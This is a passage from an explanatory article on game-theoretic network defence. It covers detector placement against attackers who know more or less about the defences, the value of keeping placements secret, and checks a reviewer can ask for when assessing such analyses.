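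They also compared the method with Snort, a widely used intrusion-prevention system, on an emulated network of 64 servers. The defender's policy adjusted when the pattern of alerts changed halfway through, and it struck a better balance than Snort between blocking the attacker and not blocking customers. But the attacker attacked at every step, whatever the defender did. The comparison therefore tests how well she adapts to a new network, not how well her policy performs against an attacker who adapts to her.

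### What it is worth to keep the attacker in the dark

The test usually gives the attacker full knowledge of the policy, and a defender may want to know how much she would gain by hiding it. *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Stealthy Intrusion Defense against MDP-Based Attackers* (Kouam and Rass, 2026) compares three attackers. The first sees where the defender has placed her detectors. The second is uncertain where they are, and she may have shaped his beliefs by leaking false clues. The third is blind and thinks every location equally likely.

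The attacker is already in the network, but the defender does not know where. He moves towards a target until the defender's next round of maintenance, which comes at a random time. A detector on his path always stops him. If there is none, he succeeds with probability $(2/3)^n$ on a path of $n$ steps, which is 44% for two steps and 13% for five.

Kouam and Rass compared the optimal placement with random placement and with guarding the shortest path. They used attack graphs for a robotic arm (9 nodes), a mobile warehouse robot called the MiR100 (16 nodes) and Unguard, a deliberately insecure web application (33 nodes).

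| Network | Detectors | Attacker's success, optimal placement | Attacker's success, shortest-path rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiR100 | 5 | 0.025 | 0.167 |
| Unguard | 5 | 0.09 | 0.275 |

On the MiR100, the best placement and its results were the same for all three attackers, so hiding the detectors gained the defender nothing. Many of the routes pass through the same few nodes, and an attacker usually has only one good way forward whatever he believes. With a single detector, even the shortest-path rule found the best node. On Unguard, which has four largely separate lines of attack and no common bottleneck, the best placement depended on what the attacker knew. Guarding the shortest path hardly helped there, since the attacker could take a parallel route.

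For the value of secrecy itself, the clearest figures come from a small worked example. The attacker has two short paths, each of which succeeds 80% of the time if unguarded, and a longer one that succeeds 35% of the time. The defender has one detector and four places to put it, one on each short path and two on the long one. An attacker who sees it takes the free short path and succeeds with probability 0.80. Kouam and Rass give 0.60 for an attacker who thinks all four places equally likely. (Their example also sends him down the path he thinks likelier to be guarded, which is backwards, but swapping the two short paths repairs it.)

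The figure of 0.60 understates the benefit of secrecy because it averages over all four places, and the defender has no reason to put her only detector on the long path. If she tosses a coin to choose between the two short paths and keeps the result secret, an attack succeeds with probability 0.40 on either short path and 0.35 on the long one. The attacker can therefore do no better than 0.40, even if he knows about the coin toss. Kouam and Rass consider only fixed placements, because organisations find randomised ones hard to carry out, so they leave out the form of secrecy that still works against a well-informed attacker.

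A placement designed for the attacker's beliefs provably does at least as well on average as one designed for an attacker who sees everything, but this guarantee holds only if he has those beliefs. A defender who relies on false clues should also test her placement against an attacker who knows they are false, to find out how much worse it would perform after a leak. The model also does not account for detectors that miss, as real ones sometimes do.

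### What a reviewer should ask for

A reviewer of a finished analysis can begin by asking for an exact solution of a smaller case. The analyst shrinks the problem until backward induction or a linear programme can solve it, runs the approximate method on the same problem, and compares the two solutions. Hammar and colleagues computed exact equilibria for one to three servers, although their full network has 64. The smaller case has to keep whatever makes the full problem difficult. With only one site to attack, for example, the policy "always follow the signal" would pass the test because the attacker could not switch to another site.

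The analysis should also include simple baselines, such as an equal division of effort, a greedy rule and whatever the organisation does now. Each baseline should face the attack that is worst for it. An attack designed to exploit the new policy may do little damage to the old one, so testing both against it would make the new policy look bad. Testing both against an attack designed to exploit the old policy would have the opposite effect.

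A reviewer of the adaptive-attacker test needs to know how the analyst searched for the attack, how long the search ran and whether several starting points led to the same answer. At least one search should use a different method from the one that produced the policy. People who know the system should also write a few attacks by hand. If one of these does more damage than the "best response" the computer found, the search has failed and the reported extra loss is too low.

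Finally, the analyst should vary the detection and effectiveness estimates, separately and together, and solve the attacker's problem again each time. In the original two-site example, the attacker's target under the best plan switches from B to A if an attack's chance of success at a site with one unit of hardening is 0.55 instead of 0.4. An analyst who still assumed an attack on B would report a loss of 3.12, when it is really about 3.6. In the hidden-attack version, the extra loss from always following the signal, compared with equilibrium play, rises from 0.05 to 0.18 when the sensor's accuracy falls from 90% to 70%.
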